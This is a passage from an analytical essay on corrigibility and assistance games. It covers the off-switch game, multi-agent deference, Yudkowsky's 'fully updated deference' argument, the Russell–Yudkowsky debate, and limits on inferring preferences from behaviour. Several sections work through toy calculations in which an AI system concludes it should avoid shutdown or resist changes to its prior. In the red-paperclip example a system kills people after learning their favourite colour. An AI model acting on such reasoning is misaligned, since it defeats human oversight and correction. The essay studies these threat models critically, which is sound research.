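Benavoli and colleagues repair this by letting people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then keeps separate scores for comfort and savings, and rejects an option only if another is better on both. If Alice makes no real mistakes, this test never rules out deferring to her, but it doesn't rule out booking either, because the hotel is better for her comfort. They assume that an undecided robot does nothing, so designers who wanted it to ask would have to add a rule. The repair also fails if the robot is certain of both scores and Alice does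 make mistakes, because deferring is then always worse than some alternative.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown orders strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying one (the "non-Archimedean" part of their title). A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough. If the bonus is 15 and each task is worth up to 10, the robot obeys when it has one task left but may disobey when it has two. They acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover cases where the human and robot have different beliefs about the world, as in the game by Garber and colleagues.

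### Several robots

Two robots that would each defer on their own may not defer together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its own government's approval or switch itself off. Its payoff depends on what the other system does:

| This system's choice | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
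|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best if the other system is off, and acting is best if the other system acts. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Either both systems wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as corrigible only if every system is willing to wait in every stable outcome, so this pair does not count as corrigible.

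That definition is strict, because the systems might well settle on waiting. Each does better by waiting if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to act. But if both act, they lose half of what they could have had, so the failure is harmful as well as a breach of the definition.

Adding a second robot makes the game more realistic, since AI systems increasingly work alongside others. In the cable example, the two countries also have different interests. In their formal model, Agrawal and colleagues restore a common payoff but let the robots hold different beliefs about it. If both robots know the payoffs and the human never errs, neither robot can do better than to wait. Rival governments don't share a payoff, so they would need some other way to assure each other that their systems will wait.

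## The argument that deference ends when learning ends

An assistance-game robot defers because it can learn something from the human's decision. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, named this the problem of fully updated deference. He also argues that the problem starts much earlier, because a robot that expects to learn later what people want has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded that another source of evidence could undo the robot's incentive to defer. In Yudkowsky's argument, that source is people, whom the robot can keep watching.

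### Five options and a sixth

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, starts with a case in which uncertainty does make a system accept shutdown. The system assigns probability 1/3 to each of U₁, U₂ and U₃ being the true utility function, and no single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. It also expects people's behaviour to depend on which function is true. If U₂ is true, for example, people left to themselves will pursue their own function V₂, which may differ from U₂, and the results will be fairly good by U₂.

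The system begins to optimise U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a 50% probability each. It can continue optimising U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, optimise the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to people.

A numerical example shows which it prefers. Suppose the best outcome for U₂ scores 100 on U₂ and 0 on U₃, and the best outcome for U₃ scores the reverse. An even split scores 50 on either function. People acting on their own would score 60 on whichever function is true.

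| Option | Value if U₂ is true | Value if U₃ is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Optimise the average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then optimise | 85 | 85 | 85 |

With only the first five options, the system shuts down, even though it is a better optimiser than people. More uncertainty makes shutdown look better still. If a hundred incompatible functions were left instead of two, a guess would be worth 1 on average, and people would only have to do better than that for the system to prefer shutdown. This depends on the functions being incompatible. If the system could find a compromise worth 70 by both U₂ and U₃, it would choose that and stay on.

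The last row is the option that Yudkowsky adds. The system avoids shutdown, gathers evidence until there is nothing more worth learning, and then optimises what it has learned. The 85 assumes that studying people costs 5 points and then identifies the right function 90% of the time. In general, if the right choice is worth A, the system makes it with probability q after studying, the study costs c, and people alone would achieve H, the system prefers to avoid shutdown when

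qA − c > H

Here the system needs to be right just over 65% of the time. The formula does not include the number of hypotheses. Adding hypotheses makes a blind guess worse, but it affects an informed choice only if it makes learning harder. The uncertainty that made shutdown attractive therefore gives no protection once the system can wait and learn. The argument does not apply to a system that is no better than people at getting good results, because under the formula such a system has no reason to avoid shutdown, however much it could learn.

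### Trying to keep the system uncertain

Designers might try to give the system uncertainty that it can't resolve by observation. Yudkowsky argues that this also removes the reason to accept shutdown. Shutdown was worth 60 only because people would do one thing if U₂ were true and another if U₃ were true, so the system can tell the two apart by watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases and the result would be fairly good by both functions, the system could probably find something even better by both. And if human behaviour has nothing to do with the true function, the system has no reason to defer to people.

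Any uncertainty that remains when learning ends has no further effect on behaviour, a fact that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also rely on. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the functions it considers possible. Arbital calls the function that the system ends up with T, and people's true function V. From then on, the system behaves as if T had always been its fixed objective. It has a reason to resist shutdown, and to resist any change to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to something other than T. A system clever enough to foresee this has the same reasons before it has learned anything.

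To keep deferring, the system would have to believe that its own conclusion will be worse than people's even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people want to shut it down. Ordinary decision-makers instead update on what they see and trust the result. Yudkowsky compares the belief that deference requires to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will be the fatal one. He suggests starting with the non-standard decision theories that can represent this situation.

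Jeremy Gillen remarks in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs, such as the belief that one's own design may be flawed. Building this into a realistic reasoner would be much harder, because the reasoner has to become confident about most other things.

None of this is harmful if T is close to V. Yudkowsky says that with a prior that reliably led to V, designers could tell the system to improve itself at any speed. Such a prior might be far simpler than a full description of V. But in 2017 Yudkowsky knew of no formal proposal for one that had survived criticism, and expected T to be very far from V for any prior that people could then write down. The example with three functions does not establish that T is far from V, because it leaves open whether V is one of the three.

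### Red paperclips

The best-known version of the argument answers that question by assumption. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its best guess is blue. People rush to shut it down and argue that it should let them, because it cares more about the colour than about paperclips, it isn't sure of the colour, and people left alone would fill the universe with plenty of their favourite colour. The system asks what that colour is. They say red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

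People had leverage over the system only because they knew something it didn't, and they lost that leverage after one question. Alexander grants that the example may feel like cheating, because it assumes the system has learned something dreadful. But everyone already expected the learned function to differ from the real one, and the system would resist shutdown for the same reasons if the difference were 1% or 0.1%.

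Alexander distinguishes two ways for alignment to succeed. A sovereign system is so good that nobody needs to stop it, and a corrigible one lets people stop it when it goes wrong. Nobody expects to build a good sovereign on the first attempt, so assistance games were supposed to ensure that a rough version would at least be corrigible.

### Russell and Yudkowsky reply

Alexander published responses from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objects to the complaint that learning human values only moves the problem up a level, since someone now has to get the learning rule right. He compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a good rule for learning values would almost certainly be simpler than the values themselves, but thinks this helps only with building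 a sovereign. He argues that if the rule leads to the wrong function, "its metaness doesn't help at all on corrigibility", because the system will extract what it needs from people and then pursue that function.

Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to the sixth option, which is to do nothing and keep observing. Under the theorem, the robot should announce any action it has in mind and wait, unless it already knows what the human will decide. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask.

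Russell is right about the observing, but the sixth option also includes avoiding shutdown beforehand and optimising afterwards. We can apply the off-switch theorem to that whole plan. If people never err and judge the plan by the same function the system is trying to maximise, the system loses nothing by asking. In the table above they would approve, because 85 is more than 60. The system gains by not asking only if it thinks people might refuse a plan it rates highly. If it puts the chance of refusal at 30%, asking is worth 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5, which is 7.5 less than going ahead. In Arbital's example the system could well expect such refusals, since people go by V₂ or V₃ while it goes by U₂ or U₃. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that people and the system use the same function.

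### When the system stops asking

Russell pictures a system that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. He expects it to act cautiously, ask permission and observe as long as it could learn more. Yudkowsky replies that the system will stop exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can anticipate that point.

Deference can end before exploration does. Under the threshold from Agrawal and colleagues, a robot defers only if the size of its estimate of an action's value is at most σ²/(2β). Suppose Rob thinks a booking is worth 8 points to Alice, with a standard deviation of 20, and β is 10. The limit is 20, so he asks. Suppose he then observes Alice's tastes, with an error of standard deviation 20 each time, and his estimate stays at 8. The limit falls to 10 after one observation and to about 6.7 after two, so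 after the second he books without asking, even though he still thinks there is a 24% chance that the booking is bad for her.

That is a sensible policy for hotels if Rob's beliefs are accurate. When the stakes are much higher, a well-designed system would study for much longer. If it expected the future to last a billion years, it could spend a thousand of them learning about human values and give up only a millionth of its time. Yudkowsky's point about exploration therefore gives little reason to fear that a system with good hypotheses would stop too soon, but the point does matter for a system with bad hypotheses, because it can study for a thousand years without ever considering the right one.

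### A prior that excludes the truth

Russell objects mainly to those hypotheses. The system can be sure of something as bad as paperclips only if its designers gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colours. He thinks the example then only repeats the familiar point that a system with a fixed, known objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

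Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays there whatever people do, but one that starts at one in a billion can reach even odds after about 30 independent observations, if each is twice as likely on that hypothesis as on its rivals. One step in the proof by Milli and colleagues about when blind obedience is optimal also requires the prior to give positive probability to the human's true reward weights.

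In principle, designers could include the true utility function by using a prior over all possible computer programs, which would give some probability to every computable utility function. But no machine can reason exactly with that prior, and the designers would still need a model of how people would behave if each of those functions were theirs. Without that model, the system couldn't use people's behaviour to choose between the programs.

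Russell has a second defence for cases where the prior excludes the true function U*. Suppose it includes a U′ that is 0.1% different, meaning that a system maximising U′ gives people at least 99.9% of what they would have got from U*. They would probably still be far better off than on their own. In the numbers used above, they would get at least 99.9 instead of 60.

This follows because Russell defines the difference by the result, whereas Alexander's 0.1% was a difference between the functions themselves. Two functions can give nearly the same values to almost everything people have experienced but very different values to the outcome a powerful optimiser would choose. Russell makes this point about objectives that leave out some of the variables. How much people lose from a small error in the function is a separate question, and partly an empirical one. Arbital allows for some harmless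 errors. The two functions might have the same best achievable outcome, or the system might lose more by fighting people than it could gain from a slight disagreement.

In his final answer, which does not depend on paperclips, Yudkowsky argues that any rule "we or anybody knows how to state", updated until further evidence is no longer worth gathering, will end with an average so far from human values that maximising it destroys everything people care about. He allows that a simple rule that works may exist, but if someone built a system with that rule and missed a line of the code, the system would not let them put the line back.

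This claim covers every variant of the proposal, and nobody in the exchange proves it. The toy examples can't prove it because each specifies a single set of hypotheses. Yudkowsky does say that for any rule clear enough to mean something, it would be possible to show how it kills people. But showing this one rule at a time would be weaker than proving a theorem about all of them. Russell's side has a comparable gap, since nobody has yet written down a prior and a human model and shown that they lead close enough to V.

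Alexander did not take a side and suggested that the disagreement is ultimately about whether the system could end up with a wrong and uncorrectable model of what people want.

### If the truth is among the hypotheses

Some defenders of assistance games argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Suppose V is one of the functions the system considers. The system refuses to shut down because it believes people will do better, by V, if it stays on. The refusal is good for them if this belief is true, and otherwise it is a mistake of the kind that more capable systems should make less often. On this view, two ordinary difficulties remain. The prior might exclude V, and competition might lead developers to select systems for how much they get done instead of how accurate their beliefs are.

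This argument succeeds in the case it assumes, and it shows that resisting shutdown differs from harming people. But it sets aside the case that worried the critics. Many of them doubt that anyone will find a value-learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data, and they wanted corrigibility as a second chance in case the procedure was wrong. On the more modest reading, fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about the utility function does not provide that second chance, so designers still need a learning procedure that is right in the limit. Greater capability will not necessarily correct an error in the procedure, because the procedure helps to define what the system counts as a mistake.

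Uncertainty may still be useful before the limit. The limit could be a long way off, or research on how people think could improve quickly enough that the best available prior is always good enough for the systems in use at the time. But developers would have to replace the old prior with the better one, and by Yudkowsky's argument a capable system would resist that as it resists shutdown. Relying on better priors is safer if developers make the replacement while people can still enforce it.

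### Whether evidence can reveal the mistake

A commenter on Gillen's post proposed that a system that learns from its mistakes is already corrigible. Gillen replied that such a system accepts correction only for a while, because the mechanism behind this behaviour stops working after enough updates. The commenter answered that Bayesian updates never stop. People are extremely confident that the sun will rise in the east, but they would change their minds after a few failed sunrises. If people gave a system evidence against its view at odds of a billion to one, it should start looking for hypotheses it had missed. The commenter thinks it is unreasonable to ask for more, since a rational system can't defer forever to people who keep contradicting themselves.

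The commenter is wrong that even a very high probability has a 50% chance of falling at the next update. Bayes' rule implies that the expected change is zero, so a system that is 99.9% confident can expect many small rises and, very occasionally, a large fall. But the commenter's main point does not depend on this claim. A system that can invent new hypotheses when its old ones fail is much harder to trap than one with a fixed list.

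Alexander's post contains two versions of the paperclip example, and whether such a system would recover depends on which one it is in. In one, the system has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If people rush to stop it making any of these, all three theories have predicted badly, and a system that could think of a fourth might well do so. Russell's charge about the prior fits this version.

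In the version where the system asks people for their favourite colour, its goal is to make paperclips, and it consults people only about the colour. It has no theory that people want paperclips. It can predict exactly how they will scream and why, so their reactions don't prompt it to look for a new hypothesis. The mistake is in the rule that turns facts about people into a goal, so a wider prior over favourite colours would not help. The same kind of mistake appears in the example from Soares and colleagues of a system that drugs people to satisfy them.

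### The premises each side needs

Yudkowsky's argument has two conclusions, which need different premises. The first is that the system will avoid shutdown. This requires the system to expect that it will get better results than people would, even after subtracting what it loses by learning and resisting, and that people might stop it when, by its own standard, they shouldn't. It does not have to be wrong about human values. The second conclusion is that avoiding shutdown ends in disaster, which requires T to be far from V in a way that no evidence the system gathers will correct.

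Russell can accept the first conclusion and still be right that people will be fine, but only if the prior includes V or a function whose best outcome is nearly optimal according to V. The human model must also let the system identify that function from people's behaviour, and the system must keep learning until it has done so.

Let r be the probability that T is far from V, and suppose people get 100 points if T is close, 0 if it is far, and 60 if they shut the system down in time. Without a working switch, they can expect 100(1 − r), which is better than the 60 they would get by managing alone as long as r is below 40%. A switch that always works, and that people press only when T is far from V, adds 60r. If r is 1%, the switch adds 0.6 points, and Russell could reasonably regard it as a minor precaution. If r is 95%, as Yudkowsky might say of any rule we can now state, the switch adds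 57 of the 62 points people can expect. Neither the off-switch game nor the example with three functions gives any way to estimate r.

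## Disputes over which proposal the models describe

In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Russell complained that MIRI's argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". That complaint is fair only if there is one definite proposal, but people who work on assistance games describe these games in at least three ways.

### Three readings of an assistance game

An assistance game can be an algorithm. Engineers write down a prior over reward functions and a model of the human, and a program computes the robot's best actions from them. It can also be a specification, which describes how a good assistant would behave but not how to build one. Or it can restate the problem that AI researchers should work on, in which a person who knows the goal must communicate it to a machine that doesn't.

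| Reading | What an advocate claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A machine that runs this program will help people | The program is too hard to run, or does harm when its prior or human model is slightly wrong |
| Specification | A machine that behaved like this would be a good assistant | The ideal assistant does something people don't want |
| Research problem | Researchers learn more from this game than from a machine with a known objective | The game leaves out whatever makes the real problem hard |

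Carey's robot with the wrong sign is a serious problem for the algorithm but much less of a problem for the specification, because nobody specifies a wrong sign.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on both the CIRL paper and the off-switch paper, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool for studying how people convey goals to machines and what can go wrong. In Hadfield-Menell's view, building one into a current system would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, because today's methods of Bayesian inference can't track the kinds of uncertainty that such a system would need. Hadfield-Menell sees the theory as a guide to what researchers should work on, such as better estimates of how uncertain a learned utility function is.

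Hadfield-Menell had earlier told Perry (2019), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that CIRL is a new definition of what makes an AI system rational. Under the usual definition, a machine is rational if it is good at achieving its own goals. CIRL applies this test to the person and the machine together. Engineers write an objective, run the system, dislike the result and change the objective. The mathematics normally omits this loop, and CIRL is an attempt to include it. Hadfield-Menell added that the model is not an accurate picture of the world, and that its use of fixed preferences is not a claim that real preferences are fixed.

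A former CHAI student reads assistance games as a specification and calls them "math poetry about what we want". The student compares them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Neither explains how to build the system, although assistance games are stated in mathematics and Yudkowsky's idea is stated in English. On this view, assistance games count as a successful prediction of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, since companies did build assistants, but the former student doubts that the theory had much to do with it.

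The specification reading changes what counts as a failure. The former student argues that a perfect assistant might refuse to let people switch it off and still be what we want, just as parents who cared only about their toddler would not kill themselves because the toddler, in a rage, wished them dead. The argument covers only an assistant with the right human model and the right set of possible reward functions. The former student concedes that nobody knows how to specify these correctly, and that a system with slightly wrong ones might have very little margin for error.

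A doctoral student at CHAI, responding to Alexander's post, similarly thought that the off-switch game explains why people want corrigibility. But the student, who shares Carey's worry about designers' errors, would not implement it as an algorithm. The student estimated that fewer than half of CHAI's people focused on the safety of very advanced AI and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on CIRL, which is fewer than one in eight overall. Another student surveyed colleagues informally and found that two thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell, so Russell's position can't be treated as that of CHAI as a whole.

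An observer at one of CHAI's annual workshops thought people often mistook CIRL for CHAI's whole agenda. CIRL covers only one way for a machine to keep learning about the objective while it works. In other approaches, a person might give feedback or answer questions. The observer also worried about modelling people as agents with objectives. Researchers can drop that assumption from their own analysis if it misleads them, but a machine that relies on it can drop it only if its designers planned for that.

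The former student replied in the comments that objecting to the fixed reward function would be right if the plan were to run the game's optimal strategies literally, because people change over time. But the former student saw no reason for the objection to apply to intelligent systems in general, and argued that because every system will be misspecified somehow, critics should explain exactly how a given error leads to bad behaviour.

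### Where the game is a design

Critics who treat CIRL as a proposed algorithm have some basis for this in the original papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, but they also present an approximate algorithm and end by recommending that people design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". In the off-switch paper, they conclude that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs", and they include a section on incentives for system designers. Filan pointed out that this section fits poorly with the idea that the model is a purely analytical tool. Hadfield-Menell explained that the section was meant to cover a designer who doesn't know how error-prone the user will be, but that is still advice about building something.

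Russell usually presents the game as a design. On Russell's lecture slides, the robot "solves a formally defined assistance game", and Russell (2019) names a method for solving it by turning it into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see θ, the human's reward parameter. According to *How to make AI that works, for us* in Science Focus, researchers can define a formal problem so that machines that solve it are "guaranteed to be beneficial to us".

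Other researchers at Berkeley have built such solvers. In the original method, the planner has to choose a rule for the human that gives an action for every value of θ. With 5 human actions and 10 values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows θ. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's best strategy was to teach, and the robot did better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

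An advocate can choose any of the three readings, but has to accept its drawbacks along with its benefits. The guarantee in Science Focus applies to a machine that solves the game, so anyone who relies on it has to answer objections about wrong priors and intractable calculations. An advocate who answers that the game only describes good behaviour gives up the guarantee, because describing good behaviour doesn't make a real machine behave well.

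Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* gives a more modest account of the agenda, in which researchers first work out what can go wrong when people are directly involved in training a model, and then build tools that help the model learn what people want.

### Training selects behaviour

To use a solver like the one by Malik and colleagues, an engineer must write down the prior and the human model. If either is wrong, the engineer can find and change the relevant line. Developers of deep learning systems instead choose a network, some training examples and a way to score its outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the scores. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and Alexander sees no natural place in this process to insert uncertainty about what people want.

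Suppose developers train Rob to ask Alice about a hotel only when asking is worth the interruption. When a question took one point from her, asking was worthwhile if the largest possible loss was above about 14 points. Suppose also that every hotel above €200 in the training examples carries a large possible loss and no cheaper one does. A program that tracks probabilities and applies the 14-point rule then scores perfectly, but a program that asks about every hotel above €200 behaves identically on these examples. If Rob later finds a cheap hotel in a dangerous area, where Alice could lose 40 points, the first program asks her and the second books the room.

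The off-switch theorem is about the program that tracks probabilities. It may still describe what developers want from training, but it gives them no reason to expect to get it.

Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning. Future systems may combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program, because that works better or makes the systems easier to align. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, already combines a trained network with a conventional search through possible moves. Yudkowsky agreed that engineers can train some systems to pursue simple goals in environments that the engineers fully understand. But goals about the outside world are harder, because nobody knows how to write a score for the actual paperclips in front of a webcam, only for the webcam's image.

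Developers can introduce a prior indirectly by drawing θ at random in a simulator, hiding it from the network, and scoring the network by how well it serves a simulated human. To get the best possible score, the network has to behave in those games as if its prior were the distribution they drew θ from. Researchers have trained networks on assistance games, so assistance games and network training are compatible. But the scores constrain behaviour only in games like the ones in training, and developers who train a language model on people's ratings do not usually draw a θ.

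Researchers disagree about how relevant assistance games are to modern deep learning. One alignment researcher considers them mostly irrelevant, with moderate confidence. A former CHAI student disagrees, because developers could use deep learning to build what the game describes. But the former student now works mostly on how to make a trained system do what its developers intend, which seems the more pressing problem.

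The mismatch also limits what critics can claim. Carey's robot and the system that makes red paperclips both start from explicit hypotheses that somebody chose, so neither example predicts what a trained language model will do.

### What researchers assume about values

When a critic objects that real people have no fixed utility function, a defender may reply that alignment researchers know this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what such researchers assume in practice in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They began with four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and collected 576 papers on value alignment that cite them. They kept the 94 that dealt with values in more than a cursory way, and two annotators read each one.

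| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | How often annotators agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

In addition, 91% of the papers did not refer to any specific group of people whose values a system should follow.

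The figure for static values is unreliable. Annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, and the scoring rules counted values as static if a paper did not explain changes in them. A paper that never discussed the matter could therefore count as assuming that values never change.

The figure for utility maximisation is more reliable, so the critic is objecting to an assumption that most of these papers use. But researchers can use an assumption in a model without believing it, as Hadfield-Menell's comments to Perry show. Smart and colleagues also note that the result is unsurprising because utility maximisation is part of the standard method for training on human feedback, which most of their starting papers use. Their survey is therefore better evidence about that research than about assistance games, and a critic of a particular proposal still has to check what it assumes.

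### A test for a fair critique

A critic can guard against attacking something nobody advocates by taking four steps:

1. Quote the proposal, including the benefit its advocates claim for it.
2. Find the assumption that produces the failure, by changing the model's assumptions one at a time.
3. Replace that assumption with one the advocates would accept.
4. Check whether the failure comes back, and whether the claimed benefit is still there.

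If a repair removes the failure and keeps the benefit, the critic has found a bad variant of the proposal. The proposal itself is at fault when the failure comes back under every reasonable repair. Some repairs remove the benefit along with the failure. For example, a household robot that asks permission before touching each plate is safe but not much help.

Milli and colleagues' result about missing features passes this test. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that agents uncertain about their utility function have "incentives to accept or seek out human oversight". The robots in Milli and colleagues' later paper are uncertain about how much weight the human gives to each feature, but they disobey too often when their model leaves out features the human cares about.

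Suppose Rob compares hotels on comfort and price, but Alice also cares about noise, which his model leaves out. Hotel A is more comfortable and cheaper than hotel B, but B is quiet, so Alice orders B. A comes out ahead under any positive weights on comfort and low price, so however uncertain Rob is about the weights, he takes her order for a mistake and books A. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot can disobey this way in the first round and that it never really recovers.

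This failure comes from assuming that the list of features is complete. Designers could give Rob a longer list, since he can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but they may not know what they have missed. Hadfield-Menell's example is Facebook, which has data on how much people use the site but not on how much they regret using it. A company takes a long time to discover such a gap, and longer to find a way to measure what was missing.

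Another repair is to let Rob suspect that his list is incomplete. Suppose he gives this a 5% chance and thinks that, if the list is incomplete, Alice would order a hotel like B half the time. If the list is complete, she orders such a hotel only by mistake. If she makes that mistake 1% of the time, her order raises his suspicion from 5% to 72%, and he has good reason to obey. If she makes it 10% of the time, his suspicion rises only to 21%.

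This repair therefore depends on Rob knowing how often Alice makes mistakes. If he doesn't, he may be unable to tell whether she has made a mistake or his list is incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell thinks that in some cases no amount of watching her would settle it. The failure then recurs as a problem with the human model. The repair still has some benefit, because a robot that considers a much wider range of reward functions does best to obey for a long initial period. But Alice then has to give it much more information before it becomes useful. Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers, so this critique is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

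The red-paperclip example is weaker. The proposal that Russell defends on Astral Codex Ten starts from "some weak prior", so one repair is to assign some probability to wishes other than paperclips. In the version where the system's goal is mistaken, the repair is to give it Russell's proposed goal of satisfying people's preferences as a whole. Neither repaired model predicts that the system will kill everyone.

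The repaired system may still resist being switched off, so the critique counts against anyone who promised that a rough early version would accept correction. It is a weaker objection to the specification reading, which allows an ideal assistant to refuse correction.

### Proposals too vague to fail

Advocates can make the opposite mistake by keeping a proposal so vague that no model can count against it. An advocate might object that every toy model has the wrong prior, without ever naming a better one. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged to Filan that much of the work on assistance games lacks a rigorous way to choose priors, and suggested different approaches for different purposes. A company with many customers could fit the prior to data about them, while someone looking for the worst case should consider as broad a set of utility functions as possible. A critic can test either approach, but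 only after the advocate chooses one.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risks, but none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample was small, and Navaie alone scored the papers. The contrast is still relevant here, because an advocate can freely admit that a model is unrealistic without saying what result would show the proposal to be wrong.

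The meaning of θ can also be too vague. Hadfield-Menell suggested that θ could stand for a person's welfare, which could plausibly stay fixed. But people may not know what is best for them, and the link between their welfare and their behaviour may be very complicated. θ could instead stand for how someone feels from day to day, in which case behaviour is a better guide but θ keeps changing. In the original game, θ must stay fixed, the human must know it, and the robot must be able to infer it from the human's behaviour. Advocates are defending two different models if they treat θ as welfare when critics say that preferences change, but as daily feelings when critics say that people don't know what is good for them.

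Hadfield-Menell described a later model in which the human no longer knows θ at the start. For example, someone who has never had tea or coffee has to try both, and the robot has to allow for this before treating their choices as evidence of what they like. This variant is specific enough that a critic can look for cases where it fails, such as a person who tries one bad cup of coffee and never orders it again.

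## Whether preferences can be inferred from behaviour

A robot that sees Alice order coffee needs a human model to conclude that she likes coffee. In an assistance game, the designers supply that model. Their job would be easier if the robot could learn from Alice's behaviour both what she wants and what mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough to learn both. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

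### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy, π, as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R, whose values range from −1 to 1. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

The robot has to find the right pair. The theorem assumes the easiest case, in which the robot knows the person's whole policy from the start. Further watching can't help, because the robot can already predict everything the person will do.

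Suppose Alice can order coffee or tea and always orders coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Alice's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

Suppose Alice chooses coffee over tea. She may like coffee and act on that preference. She may instead dislike coffee and always act against her own interests, in which case a helpful robot should bring her tea. Or she may have no preferences, in which case it makes no difference what the robot brings. Each explanation pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing actions. Such pairs can be constructed for any policy, however complicated, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

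Their first theorem is more general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) leaves some ambiguity. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change the best behaviour. Other ambiguities disappear if the robot can watch a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the theorem can remain even then, because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

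Bayes' rule shows where the missing information would have to enter. To learn about R, the robot needs the probability of the observed policy under each reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The last factor is the robot's prior over planners. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Alice preferring coffee and preferring tea. It gives probability q to the planner that picks her favourite and 1 − q to the planner that picks the other drink. Once she orders coffee, the probability that she prefers coffee is q. If q is 0.99, that probability is 99%, and it stays at 99% after she orders a thousand more coffees, because it comes entirely from the prior over planners.

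*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to stored records of a person's past. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions. For any procedure that uses only the records, the probabilities of choosing correctly in each world add up to at most one. The procedure therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are.

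### How much the robot could lose

Not knowing R would matter little if every candidate recommended much the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from 2017 by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the candidates can disagree badly. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is V*(R) − V(π, R), where V*(R) is the highest expected reward any policy can get under R and V(π, R) is the expected reward π gets. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

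Suppose Alice's favourite drink is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the robot brings the wrong drink, she loses 2 compared with getting her favourite, which is the largest possible loss in this example. If the robot tosses a coin to choose, she loses 1 on average whichever drink she prefers, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

The regret result therefore shows that a robot with no assumptions about the planner cannot protect itself by hedging. But the result is about regret under the worst reward function, however unlikely that function is. If q is 0.99, a robot that brings coffee has an expected regret of only 0.02.

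### Why simplicity may not help

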